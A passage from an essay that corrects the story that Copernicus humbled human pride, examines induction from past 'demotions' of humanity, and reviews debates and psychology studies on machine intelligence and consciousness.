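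Danielson gives many more examples. Thomas Aquinas, the leading Christian philosopher of the Middle Ages, called the Earth the coarsest (*ignobilissima*, "most ignoble") of all bodies. Dante put hell inside the Earth and Satan at its exact centre, frozen in ice. In 1568, a quarter of a century after Copernicus's book, the French essayist Montaigne still described people as living in "the dirt and filth of the world", on the lowest storey of the house. The Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico had used even ruder words in 1486, in a work that came to be called *Oration on the Dignity of Man*, so he evidently saw no conflict between admiring people and despising the place where they lived.

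The idea that the Earth is a "tiny speck", as Freud put it, was also older than 1543. Boethius wrote in the sixth century that the Earth is only a point compared with the heavens. Hannam notes in *Deconstructing Copernicus* that writers who made this comparison were usually making a moral point about the futility of human pride. They must have thought their readers were proud, but they are unlikely to have blamed that pride on the layout of the Earth-centered universe, since they described that same universe to discourage it.

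### Copernicans who promised a promotion

If the Earth was in the worst place in the universe, moving it was an improvement. In his *Starry Messenger* of 1610, Galileo wrote that the Earth lights up the moon just as the moon lights up the Earth. He used this to argue against people who excluded the Earth from "the dance of the stars", and he denied that it was "the sump where the universe's filth and ephemera collect". In the *Dialogue* of 1632, his spokesman says that the Copernicans want to "ennoble and perfect" the Earth by placing it in heaven, from which his opponents' philosophers had banished it.

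Johannes Kepler, the German astronomer who worked out the laws of planetary motion, thought the centre would have been a poor place for humans, because God had made them to contemplate the universe and they needed to travel to observe it. He described the Earth as a boat that carried them around the Sun each year. He was also pleased that its orbit lay in the middle of the planets, with Mercury and Venus inside it and Mars, Jupiter and Saturn outside. He felt sorry for Jupiter's supposed inhabitants, and suggested that its four moons were their consolation for not living on Earth.

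Copernicus wrote that God framed the universe "for our sake", a strongly human-centred view. In the normative sense, he was more anthropocentric than Maimonides.

Galileo and Kepler were trying to win people over, so they may have exaggerated. But a promise of higher status only appeals to people who think their present status is low. Their opponents also seem to have thought of the centre as a low position. In 1640 John Wilkins, an English defender of Copernicus, listed the arguments he had to answer. One was based on the "vileness of our earth". It held that the Earth consists of baser matter than the rest of the world and must therefore be in the centre, since that is the worst place. Wilkins replied that nobody had proved the Earth to be baser than the other planets or the centre to be the worst place.

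The French historian Rémi Brague stated the revised view in the title of his article *Geocentrism as a Humiliation for Man*, which appeared in English in 1997. Geocentrism is the belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. Danielson reports that Brague found only one major medieval thinker who inferred from the Earth's central position that humans were central too, the Jewish theologian Saadia Gaon (882–942). Brague considered him "utterly out of tune with the rest of the mediaeval concert". Brague also quotes Proclus, a fifth-century Greek philosopher who thought that people perceive reality badly because they live at the far end of the universe from it. Stoffel credits the English version of the article with starting to spread the correction to a wider public from about 2000.

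These witnesses are philosophers, poets and theologians, so their writings don't show how ordinary people felt about living in the middle of the universe. At least one learned writer, Saadia, did draw the flattering conclusion. Still, people who say that geocentrism expressed human vanity are usually talking about the learned view, and the evidence is strongly against that claim.

### Two pictures of the cosmos at once

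Stoffel accepts most of this correction but thinks that historians have overdone it by replacing one simple story, that the centre was glorious, with its opposite. He distinguishes two pictures of the cosmos. In the vertical picture, the stars are at the top, the sun is halfway down and the Earth is at the bottom, and all power comes from above. In the spherical picture, power radiates from the centre and weakens with distance, so the centre is the best place. The vertical picture was associated with the old astronomy and the spherical one with the new, especially Kepler's.

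For a long time people used both the spherical picture, in which the centre was the place of honour, and the older vertical one, in which the centre was the bottom. Someone who had adopted the spherical picture might regret that the Earth had lost the centre, but take some comfort that the noble sun was now there. Someone who still thought vertically, as one could even after accepting Copernicus's astronomy, would wonder why the lowly Earth deserved to rise and the sun to sink to the bottom. Fontenelle and later tellers of the displacement story used the spherical picture, forgot that there had been another, and assumed that their ancestors had been proud of living at the centre.

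Stoffel presents the two pictures as his own model, to be judged by how well it fits the texts. One large text that fits is the *Almagestum Novum* (1651), by the Italian Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli. Graney (2011), in *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth*, summarises Riccioli's survey of the debate, which has 49 arguments for a moving Earth and 77 against, each with the other side's reply. One Copernican argument is that the sun belongs in the centre because the centre is the noblest place and the sun is nobler than the Earth. Riccioli replies that the Earth may be nobler than the sun, because it is the home of living things and of humans, and that people often think of the centre as low, as when they put hell there.

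The first reply is that the centre is prestigious and belongs to the Earth, while the second is that the centre has no prestige. Riccioli used the two pictures side by side six years before Cyrano's book appeared.

Stoffel also finds something human-centred in the old astronomy, in the Earth's rest rather than its position. The heavenly bodies circled for ever while the Earth stayed still and received what it needed from them, so they could serve the Earth even if it had the worst place in the cosmos. According to Stoffel, people on both sides at first cared much more about whether the Earth was at rest than about whether it was central.

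Several of Riccioli's arguments support this. The Copernicans objected that it was absurd for the vast sphere of the stars to circle the tiny Earth for the Earth's sake. Their opponents replied that the Earth has its own nobility as the home of the rational animal, although everything ultimately serves the glory of God. The Copernicans also argued that rest is nobler than motion, so the corruptible Earth ought to be the one that moves. They added that the Earth should travel because it carries the being who measures and contemplates God's works, the same idea as in Kepler's image of the boat. Both sides thought that rest, nobility and the needs of human observers were relevant, so human-centred reasoning was common in this debate and not confined to the opponents of Copernicus.

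### What the opponents argued

In 1543 an educated person had good grounds for believing that the Earth stood still. As Hannam describes it, the Bible, Aristotle and everyday experience all agreed. The Psalms describe the earth's foundations as immovable. People expected a moving Earth to sweep them off their feet and a spinning one to fling them outwards. The French theologian Nicole Oresme had answered part of this case in 1377 by arguing that an arrow shot straight up from a rotating Earth would share the Earth's motion and land where it started, so its fall could not settle whether the Earth rotates. Copernicus used a similar argument, which showed only that the Earth could be moving.

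By the end of the century, Copernicus's opponents had a good alternative in the system of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, in which the planets circle the sun while the sun and moon circle a motionless Earth. An observer on Earth would see the sun, moon and planets move in exactly the same way in either system. Tycho's followers could also accept the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter, which Galileo saw through his telescope, because the phases show that Venus goes round the sun and the moons show that something goes round Jupiter. Cambria and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they cite these observations as "irrefutable evidence" that the Earth was not the centre.

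Critics could also ask why the stars never appeared to shift. If the Earth moves round the sun, we see each star from a slightly different place every six months, so its position in the sky should change a little, as a nearby tree's position seems to change when one walks past it. Astronomers call this change parallax, and nobody could detect any. Copernicus answered that the stars were too far away for us to see it. He was correct, but his only evidence at the time was that his theory required it.

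The answer also created a new difficulty about the size of the stars. Let $R$ be the distance from the Earth to the sun and $D$ the distance to a star. In six months the Earth moves by $2R$, so the star should shift by an angle $p \approx 2R/D$. If the star looks $\alpha$ wide, its real width is $w \approx \alpha D$. Dividing the width of the star by the width of the Earth's orbit gives

$$\frac{w}{2R} \approx \frac{\alpha}{p}.$$

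To the naked eye, the largest-looking stars seemed about two minutes of arc across, or a thirtieth of a degree. Tycho was sure that their yearly shift, $p$, was smaller than this apparent width, $\alpha$, so in the Copernican system such a star had to be wider than the Earth's whole orbit. Tycho put the sun's distance at 1,150 times the Earth's radius, which would make the star's volume at least 1,520 million times the Earth's. In his own system the stars lay just beyond Saturn, and their sizes were ordinary.

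The telescope did not remove the problem. Stars seen through small telescopes look like small discs because light spreads as it passes through the telescope's opening. Nobody fully understood this until the nineteenth century, and astronomers took the discs for the bodies of the stars. The discs were smaller than the stars looked to the naked eye, but the telescope would also have revealed a smaller parallax, and astronomers still found none. Riccioli measured the discs of 21 stars and calculated that, if Copernicus was right, the stars were comparable in size to the Earth's orbit or possibly much larger. The Copernicans could only appeal to the power of God. Philips Lansbergen, a Dutch Copernican, accepted the giant stars in 1629 and said that they gave people an idea of God's infinity.

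Riccioli's other main objection came from physics. Galileo had argued that no experiment could reveal the Earth's motion, just as nothing in the cabin of a smoothly sailing ship reveals that the ship is moving. But unlike the ship, the Earth spins, so the ground near the equator moves east faster than ground farther north. A cannonball fired northwards should therefore keep some of the extra speed and land east of its target. Riccioli believed that the best gunners could put a shot into the mouth of an enemy's cannon and would have noticed the deflection. By the same reasoning, a ball dropped from a great height should land slightly to the east.

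These effects are real but very small. Physicists now name the sideways one after Gustave Coriolis. In 1679 Isaac Newton suggested to Robert Hooke that a drop of 20 or 30 yards might be enough to show the eastward shift, and Hooke tried the experiment without success. The shift is roughly $\tfrac{1}{3}\,\omega g t^3 \cos\phi$, where $\omega$ is the Earth's rate of rotation, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $t$ the time of the fall and $\phi$ the latitude. In London, the drop Newton proposed would produce a shift of between one and two millimetres.

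Riccioli was a careful experimenter. To time falling balls he needed a pendulum that swung once per second, and in one attempt to calibrate it, he and nine other Jesuits counted 86,999 swings over a day and a night. He used his measurements to test Galileo's idea that a falling stone only seems to speed up, because its motion combines two steady circular motions. He found that the balls sped up much more than this idea allowed.

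Graney counts only two religious arguments among the 77 against the Earth's motion, and Riccioli rejected both. Religion still mattered. Tycho recommended his system partly because it did not offend Holy Scripture, and the Inquisition tried Galileo in 1633. As a Jesuit, Riccioli was committed to rejecting the motion of the Earth, and the historian Edward Grant thinks biblical and theological arguments were decisive for him. Graney disagrees, but we cannot tell from a list of arguments which ones persuaded the man who compiled it. The list does show that someone going only by the evidence in 1651 could reasonably have rejected Copernicus's theory.

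### How much wounded pride explains

Judging from what people wrote, wounded pride explains very little of the resistance to Copernicus. His opponents gave reasons from astronomy, physics and scripture. When they did mention the Earth's rank, they sometimes made the unflattering argument that it belonged in the centre because it was vile.

People rarely admit to believing something out of vanity, so its absence from the arguments does not prove that nobody felt it. But the history of acceptance doesn't fit the vanity explanation well either. Astronomers came round to Copernicus because Newton's theory of motion and gravity explained how the Earth could circle the sun, while Tycho's system had no such explanation. Physics changed a great deal between Riccioli's time and the general acceptance of Newton's theory, but nobody has shown that people became less proud. Nor did astronomers wait for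 direct proof, which came only when Friedrich Bessel first measured a star's parallax in 1838 and Foucault's pendulum showed the Earth's rotation in 1851.

Professional pride may have played a part. The Dominican friar Giovanni Maria Tolosani, who wrote the earliest known critique of *De revolutionibus*, praised its mathematics but complained that an astronomer should not settle questions that belonged to natural philosophers. He wrote that an inferior science takes its principles from a superior one. This may have been a sincere view about method, since astronomers then did not claim to explain why anything moved. It also resembles how Turing expected experts to behave if a computer could take over their work. In both cases, people would be protecting the rank of their profession rather than the rank of the human species.

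Darwin is a better example for the displacement story. Cambria and colleagues recall the 1860 Oxford debate in which Bishop Samuel Wilberforce attacked the theory of evolution on theological and moral grounds and ridiculed what it implied about human dignity. Accounts of what he said vary, but critics at the time complained that the theory degraded people. Hurt feelings probably made some of them more hostile than the evidence justified. But du Bois-Reymond thought the same theory put humans in their proper place at the head of the animals.

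Turing's own comparison with Copernicus survives the correction better than Freud's, because it was about scripture and not about pride.

### From place to intellect

Stoffel thinks that people keep the story of humiliation, though it is doubtful and unpleasant, because it is secretly flattering. In its cheerful version, the ancients got their dignity from where they lived, which they had done nothing to earn because somebody else had put them there. The moderns lost that dignity but gained a better one by discovering the truth with their own intelligence and being brave enough to accept it. People rather enjoy the humiliation because accepting it helps earn them this new dignity, which rests on the human mind instead of on humanity's location.

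Danielson suspects the same thing. He summarises the moral as "We're truly very special because we've shown that we're not so special." He admits that he can't prove his suspicion, which is to his credit, because he and Stoffel are explaining a belief by the vanity of those who hold it, just as the tellers of the story did with the geocentrists. Whether Fontenelle was vain has no bearing on whether he was right about the Middle Ages, which we can judge from the passages by Maimonides and Aquinas.

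If those passages are representative, the basis of human dignity did not move from place to mind in the way the story describes. Most medieval thinkers had not based human dignity on living in the centre, so Copernicus had no such dignity to take away. Riccioli's reply about the rational animal derives the Earth's nobility from the humans on it, rather than the reverse, and the Latin tradition had long defined humans by their reason. The tellers of the story made human dignity depend almost entirely on intelligence, by treating humanity's central place as an illusion that intelligence had exposed.

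Astronomy could never have threatened a dignity based on intelligence, because every discovery that made the Earth seem smaller or less central was also further proof of how clever people were. A machine that thinks better than people do would threaten it, because intelligence was supposed to make up for the earlier losses. Stoffel doesn't discuss machines, but his account explains why someone brought up on the displacement story might find this loss harder to accept than the others.

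Cambria and colleagues respond by again changing the basis of human dignity. They say it need not depend on being the most intelligent, and can rest instead on interpreting oneself, responding ethically to others, and having "the courage to live without flattering illusions". They keep the cheerful Copernican story's praise for human courage but give up its praise for human intelligence.

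## What past displacements can show about machine intelligence

People who tell the displacement story often infer from it that because humans were wrong about being special before, they are probably wrong about their intelligence too. Noema's *AI Is Evolving* likens the arrival of AI to the shock of Copernicus's astronomy. The science magazine Nautilus states the general rule that humans are "more likely to be mediocre than exceptional".

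Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. In several past cases, people believed that humans were special in some respect.
2. In each case they were wrong.
3. Those cases are a fair sample, and the belief about intelligence is of the same kind.
4. So the belief that human intelligence is special is probably wrong.

Unlike Turing's charge of pride, this argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A forecaster who has been wrong three times deserves less trust, even if the mistakes were honest. But the argument works only if "special" means that nothing could surpass human intelligence. If it means only that nothing on Earth has done so yet, showing that humans are not special would require an actual rival.

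The first two premises are weaker than they look. Geocentrism was a mistake about astronomy, but most educated people did not take it as a claim to human privilege. Darwin's case fits better, because many people did believe that God had created humans separately from the animals. Freud's fits badly, because people had never generally believed that they were masters of their own minds. St Paul complained more than eighteen centuries before Freud that he did the evil he did not want to do.

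### Counting the demotions

Suppose all three cases count. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating what comes next after a run of similar results. It assumes that every case has the same unknown chance $p$ of ending in a demotion, and that at the outset every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $s$ demotions in $n$ cases, the probability that the next case is also a demotion is

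$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,s+1}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}{\int_0^1 p^{\,s}(1-p)^{n-s}\,dp}=\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

Three demotions in three cases give the prediction a probability of $(3+1)/(3+2)=0.8$, but this figure depends on which cases are counted. Humans have also turned out to be unusual in some ways. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky (1971), in *Darwin Versus Copernicus*, named two. Humans cope with their surroundings mainly through culture, which they pass on by teaching instead of through their genes, and they know that they exist, that they will die and that they evolved. A third is that humans live in one of the rare places where complex life can survive. Adding these three cases gives $(3+1)/(6+2)=0.5$, so the argument no longer favours either answer.

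| Cases counted | Demotions | Total | Probability that the next is a demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copernicus, Darwin and Freud | 3 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Darwin only | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The original three and three in which humans proved unusual | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

A critic could dispute the added cases as well. Biologists have described traditions that chimpanzees and whales learn from others of their own species, so human culture may differ from that of other animals only in degree. Someone who accepts the induction could also add demotions, such as the refutation of the old claim that only humans make tools. Nobody has a neutral list of everything people have believed about their own specialness, or a rule for deciding whether "only humans make tools" and "only humans reason" are two beliefs or one.

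The way people chose the original cases is a bigger problem. Freud and his successors listed the earlier demotions to introduce a new one. A list limited to demotions could be compiled for almost any value of $p$, so it provides hardly any evidence about $p$, and the estimate should stay close to the 0.5 it started from. Similarly, a patient would learn little about a surgeon's success rate from a list of three successful operations if the surgeon said nothing about the others.

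Laplace's rule also requires cases of the same kind, whereas these displacements concern location, ancestry, self-knowledge and ability. The first three were discoveries about what was already true. A machine can surpass humans only if somebody builds it, and a past mistake about the Earth's location is very little evidence about whether engineers will succeed.

Darwin's case is the most relevant, more for the content of his theory than for adding to the number of past displacements. If natural selection produced human minds from simpler ones in small physical steps, then intelligence can come from parts that have none. That is a reason to think machines could be intelligent too, and it does not depend on the displacements attributed to Copernicus and Freud.

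### The Copernican principle and Carter's limit on it

Cosmologists use a more careful version of the idea that humans aren't special, called the Copernican principle. It is the working assumption that our position in the universe is not special. They apply it mostly at the scale of galaxies and above, where the universe looks much the same in every direction, and would give it up if observations contradicted it.

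In *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, a paper for a 1973 symposium marking 500 years since Copernicus's birth, Brandon Carter complained of "exaggerated subservience" to the Copernican principle. He accepted that we must not assume without reason that we are at the centre, but he objected to the further "dogma" that our situation cannot be privileged in any sense. In its most extreme form, he said, this dogma led to the steady-state theory, in which the universe looks much the same at all times as well as in all places. But observers need particular temperatures and chemical elements, so they should not expect to find themselves at a random place or time.

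One of Carter's examples, which he took from the physicist Robert Dicke, concerns the age of the universe. Physicists had noticed that the rate at which the universe expands matches, to within a few powers of ten, a number calculated from the mass of the proton. Some thought that this coincidence called for exotic physics, such as a force of gravity that changes over time. Dicke pointed out in 1961 that life seems to need heavy elements, which did not exist in the early universe, and that much later few bright stars will be left. Observers should therefore expect the universe to be roughly as old as a typical star lives, a time $t$. In units that set the speed of light and the constants of gravity and quantum theory to one, $t$ is very roughly $m_p^{-3}$, where $m_p$ is the mass of the proton. The expansion rate $H$ is roughly one divided by the age, so

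$$H \sim \frac{1}{t} \sim m_p^{3}.$$

The coincidence follows from ordinary physics once we account for someone being there to notice it. Carter called this reasoning the weak anthropic principle, by which our location is "necessarily privileged to the extent of being compatible with our existence as observers". He also proposed a strong version, that the universe itself must allow observers at some stage, but admitted that it was more questionable. In *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"* (2011), Ellis still ranked the anthropic principle among the most controversial proposals in the field. In *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, a 2004 talk, Carter described it as a way of assigning probabilities before looking at the evidence and placed it between a looser "ubiquity" principle and a stricter "autocentric" one.

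The weak version is enough to show that humans' lead over chimpanzees is no evidence that humans are near a limit on intelligence. Only a creature with considerable intelligence can ask whether it is the cleverest, and the first species on a planet to ask will probably be the cleverest one there. So humans should expect to be cleverer than the other animals on Earth whether or not much better minds are possible.

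### Conscious aliens and doubtful robots

The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026), in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, apply Copernican reasoning to consciousness, meaning felt experience. They call a creature behaviourally sophisticated if it can pursue goals, communicate and cooperate in complex ways, whatever goes on inside it. They assume such creatures evolve at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. If only humans among them were conscious, we would be inexplicably lucky. So unless we have evidence to the contrary, we should assume we are not specially privileged.

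This reasoning fails if it is applied to every human trait. Humans have ten fingers, for example, but it isn't surprising that boulders don't. Schwitzgebel and Pober therefore restrict it to striking properties. Any particular five-card hand is improbable, but only one like a royal flush makes people suspect the dealer. Schwitzgebel and Pober think that being the only conscious species would be similarly striking.

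They also restrict the group with which we compare ourselves. We already know that we differ from lumps of coal, so "things containing carbon" is a useless comparison group, but we don't know whether sophisticated aliens have experiences. Carter's qualification raises a difficulty, because if only conscious beings count as observers, the comparison leaves out the aliens in question. Schwitzgebel and Pober avoid this by defining observers by their behaviour.

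The principle alone does not imply that all sophisticated aliens are conscious. If only a tenth of them were, our luck in being conscious would not be very remarkable. The two philosophers add that a division between conscious and unconscious species should go with some important difference between them, such as an inability to learn. When an alien shows no such difference, we should presume that it is conscious.

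Schwitzgebel and Pober refuse to extend this presumption to many present and near-future robots, even ones that behave as impressively as the alien. Their reason is mimicry. A harmless snake shakes its tail in dry brush because predators react to the sound as they would to a rattlesnake's, even though the sound is not a sign of venom in the harmless snake. Similarly, a toy says "hello" because children understand the word as a greeting, and nobody infers that the toy means to greet them.

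They argue that language models have the same structure. In the first stage of training, developers reward a model only for matching human text. If the text had been different, the model's answers would have been too, even if the world were the same. In people, such sentences are signs of thought and feeling, but in the model the copying already explains them. The model's sentences are therefore poor evidence that it has experiences, though this does not show that it has none. Anyone who claims it is conscious needs another argument.

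The Copernican argument applies to aliens but not to chatbots because it works only where we are ignorant. We have no rival explanation for an alien's friendly greeting, whereas a chatbot's can be explained by its having learned to talk by copying us. Schwitzgebel and Pober grant that an alien and a robot identical in everything that matters for consciousness would either both be conscious or both not be. Their claim is about what we may infer when we don't know what matters. They also say that later training, which can reward correct answers and successful actions, makes a model less of a pure mimic, and that the argument from mimicry would not apply to machines trained mainly by dealing with the world directly.

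In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that consciousness does not require our particular chemistry, because aliens probably have different chemistry and some of them are probably conscious. This Copernican argument settles little about computers, and they disagree about chips. Pober thinks we should assume that chips cannot support consciousness until we have a reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to exclude chips if they can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour.

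The mimicry argument is much weaker against machine intelligence than against machine consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that AI might match or surpass humans in sophisticated behaviour. A program that copies a human greeting may not feel friendly, but one that learned chess from human games and now beats everybody really is better at chess.

Copernican reasoning offers some support for the idea that intelligence above ours exists. If there were a thousand sophisticated species that we could rank by intelligence, and we knew nothing else about them, the chance that humans would come first would be one in a thousand. Minds above the human level would then almost certainly exist, although that would not tell us whether anyone can build one. But nobody has observed any of the others. Pober and Schwitzgebel cite a survey in which the median scientific estimate was more than one technological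 civilisation per galaxy, so a thousand in the observable universe is cautious by that standard. But Dobzhansky had already objected that a huge number of planets proves little when nobody knows how improbable the origin of life is, and he thought humans were almost certainly alone.

### Why the human level is unlikely to be the limit

A better case for the possibility of minds more intelligent than ours comes from biology and engineering. Natural selection favours animals that leave more surviving offspring. Intelligence can help with this, but a larger brain uses more energy, and a larger head makes birth more dangerous. Selection therefore stops increasing intelligence when the disadvantages of a further increase outweigh its benefits, and there is no reason to expect that level to be the highest physically possible.

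Evolution has not finished. Edge's *Anthropocentricity* quotes the astronomer Martin Rees, who notes that the sun is less than halfway through its life and expects any creatures alive at its end to be as different from us as we are from bacteria. This counts against treating humans as the finished product, though those creatures will not necessarily be cleverer than us, since evolution has no fixed direction. A species that develops science will also start asking about its place in nature soon, by evolutionary standards, so it is likely to ask while it is only just clever enough to do so.

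People also have weaknesses that look like accidents of how they are built. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) list a very small working memory, slow reading and arithmetic, an inability to do two demanding things at once, and rapid forgetting. A computer can keep far more information available and retrieve it exactly.

Computers also differ from brains in speed. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, while signals in wires and optical fibres travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Neurons fire at most several hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor goes through billions of cycles. A neuron does more each time it fires than a processor does in one simple step, so it does not follow that a computer thinks millions of times faster. But a machine that only matched a good engineer's skill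 and worked ten times as fast would finish a ten-year project in a year, if it did not have to wait for experiments.

Copying may matter more than speed. Training a person takes decades, and their skill is lost when they die. A trained program is a file, so a company with enough computers can run a thousand copies of it the same day. The copies could divide up the work, but they would share the original's mistakes, so a thousand of them agreeing would be much weaker evidence than a thousand people agreeing independently.

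In 1965 I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work would set off an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so such a machine could design still better ones. Good's conclusion also requires that each improvement not make the next so much harder that progress stalls. The more modest claim that machines could surpass us does not depend on that assumption.

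These arguments assume that thinking is a physical process and that machines can carry it out in some form. Someone who believes thought requires a soul or living tissue will therefore reject them. For everyone else, they are much stronger evidence than the list of demotions, because they identify features of humans that a machine could improve on. They do not show that present methods will produce such a machine, or that it would take control.

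### Is there a ladder to climb?

Calling a machine "above" the human level treats intelligence as a ladder, with animals below us and superintelligence at the top. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell counts a version of this picture among the common fallacies about AI. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarises a talk in which she criticised the assumption that a chess computer's intelligence and a human's lie on one continuum.

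Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop the objection. A single score for intelligence would require a list of tasks and a weight for each, and they see no non-arbitrary way to choose either. To take an invented example, suppose that a person scores 6 at proving theorems and 8 at finding things in an unfamiliar kitchen, while a machine scores 10 and 3. If theorems have weight $w$ and kitchens $1-w$, the machine comes out ahead when

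$$10w+3(1-w) > 6w+8(1-w),$$

which means when $w$ is greater than $5/9$. A mathematician and a cook could rank the two differently, and neither would have made an error.

In practice, people judge intelligence by tasks that humans are good at, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel call anthropocentric. They point out that a dolphin could just as unfairly fault humans for poor echolocation. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and oddly bad at others. *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines* argues that current conceptions of intelligence are too human-centred and calls for a "heliocentric" view. This comparison with Copernicus can count against people who rank humans highest, but also against those who treat "human level" as a stage that every machine must pass.

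Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on only one ability, skill at designing machines, which researchers can assess without a general scale of intelligence. If intelligence is not a single quantity, however, they cannot plot the explosion as a curve of rising intelligence.

The wider objection also has a good reply. If the machine in the example scored 10 and 9, it would beat the person whatever weights anyone chose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence in much this way, as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Even a system very unlike us can be compared with us one ability at a time, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes several established approaches that work like this. The objection to a ladder therefore makes it hard to rank minds with mixed abilities, but it does not rule out a machine surpassing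 us. A machine could even take over humanity's leading role while remaining very bad at kitchen work, if it was better at the planning, research and persuasion on which power depends.

### The quarrel over "general" intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence only seems general to us. The Decoder reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

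Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues set out the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution specialised humans for surviving in the physical world. Walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, yet programmers found it much easier to make machines play chess than walk. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is weak by the standard of an ordinary chess program, and they say we call him good only because we compare him with other people. They also cite the AI researcher François Chollet, who has written that human intelligence is "only 'general' in a limited sense", though they consider that phrase a contradiction.

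Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would do well in every environment a computer could simulate. They said a brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that no brain has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny share of all possible problems and do not notice the rest. Both points can be true, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could do without limits and LeCun is describing what it can do in a lifetime. For example, a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out any computer program by hand, but most useful programs would take longer than a lifetime.

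Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method does better than every other across all possible problems. The theorem rules out a perfectly general intelligence, but since nobody faces all possible problems, a machine could still be better than people at every problem they actually have.

They suspect that people call human intelligence general partly from an "urge for self-flattery". Turing made the same charge, but they direct it at colleagues who expect human-level machines, and they offer no more evidence about motives than he did. They want researchers to aim for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also do useful things that humans cannot. They do not argue that machines will stay below us because human intelligence is limited.

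Hassabis and LeCun agreed on more than their quarrel suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that at Davos in January both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. They later sounded further apart. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun suggests that current language models are not intelligent at all, because real intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training. By that definition, a machine could outperform people at every familiar task and still not be intelligent.

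## How people react when machines threaten human uniqueness

Turing's charge of pride lacked evidence about people's motives, but social psychologists have since collected some. They show participants robots or articles about AI and measure how this changes participants' views of machines and humans. Many of these experiments test for distinctiveness threat, the discomfort people feel when another group blurs what sets their own group apart.

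### From rival groups to rival machines

The idea comes from social identity theory, which psychologists developed to explain how groups of people treat each other. According to the theory, people think of themselves partly as members of groups, and they learn what a group is by comparing it with others. Vegetarians, for instance, stand out as a group because most people eat meat. If another group becomes too similar, members feel uneasy because their own group is less distinct. They can restore the distinction by deciding that some remaining difference matters most, or by belittling the other group.

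Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, think robots are a natural rival group because people already compare humans with machines when they try to say what makes humans special. They liken a very lifelike robot to an impostor, someone who claims to belong to a group without meeting its conditions. In one experiment they cite, gay participants judged that a straight person who claimed to be gay blurred the boundary between the groups. Ferrari and colleagues argue that a robot could dilute human identity even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone, because it adds to the number of things that can pass for human.

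The theory predicts that someone who hears of a machine that reasons will either place more importance on traits other than reasoning or deny that the machine reasons. But people can also have good reasons to deny it, so denial alone does not show that their identity is threatened. Experimenters address this problem by randomly choosing who hears about the machine. The two groups should start with similar reasons and prejudices, so if their answers differ, the cause is probably what they heard.

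### What reading about AI does to people's idea of humanity

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, both then at Stanford University, became curious about people's reactions when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. People discussing its victories seemed defensive to them and soon turned to what AI could not yet do, according to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023). Santoro and Monin published five studies in 2023, with a total of 5,111 participants.

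In the first study, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on twenty attributes, which Santoro and Monin had divided into two groups.

| Group | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Shared with AI | Logic, computation, memory, language, communication, following rules, making forecasts, telling faces apart, hearing sounds, registering temperature |
| Distinctive of humans | Love, happiness, desires, beliefs, morality, spirituality, humour, personality, relationships, culture |

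The respondents rated humans above AI on all twenty attributes, by a little on the shared ones and by a lot on the distinctive ones. Their rating for computation is odd, since calculators had long been better than people at arithmetic. They may have been flattering humanity, or thought that being capable at computation includes knowing what the calculations are for.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, with half assigned to each. Everyone then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships, as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

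Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would rate the shared attributes as less essential after reading about AI, but those ratings did not fall. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they say that participants only raised their ratings of attributes they assumed AI could not yet match. People who complain of moved goalposts usually mean that others stop valuing an ability once a machine has it, but these participants valued logic and language as much as before. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so participants could rate love and humour as more essential without lowering their ratings of logic.

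The remaining experiments tested other explanations. One examined whether thinking of any non-human thing in human terms would produce the same shift, and another examined whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last, the researchers only mentioned that AI was advancing. Monin told Simmons that the distinctive attributes gained importance every time.

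This is good evidence that AI changes what people say is essential to humans, but the change could happen without people feeling threatened. Someone asked what is essential to Venice will probably mention the canals after reading about Milan, and may choose something else after reading about Amsterdam. The comparison alone makes some features more informative than others. Similarly, a person who has just read about AI, even an enthusiast for it, might mention love because it now seems a useful way to tell humans from AI.

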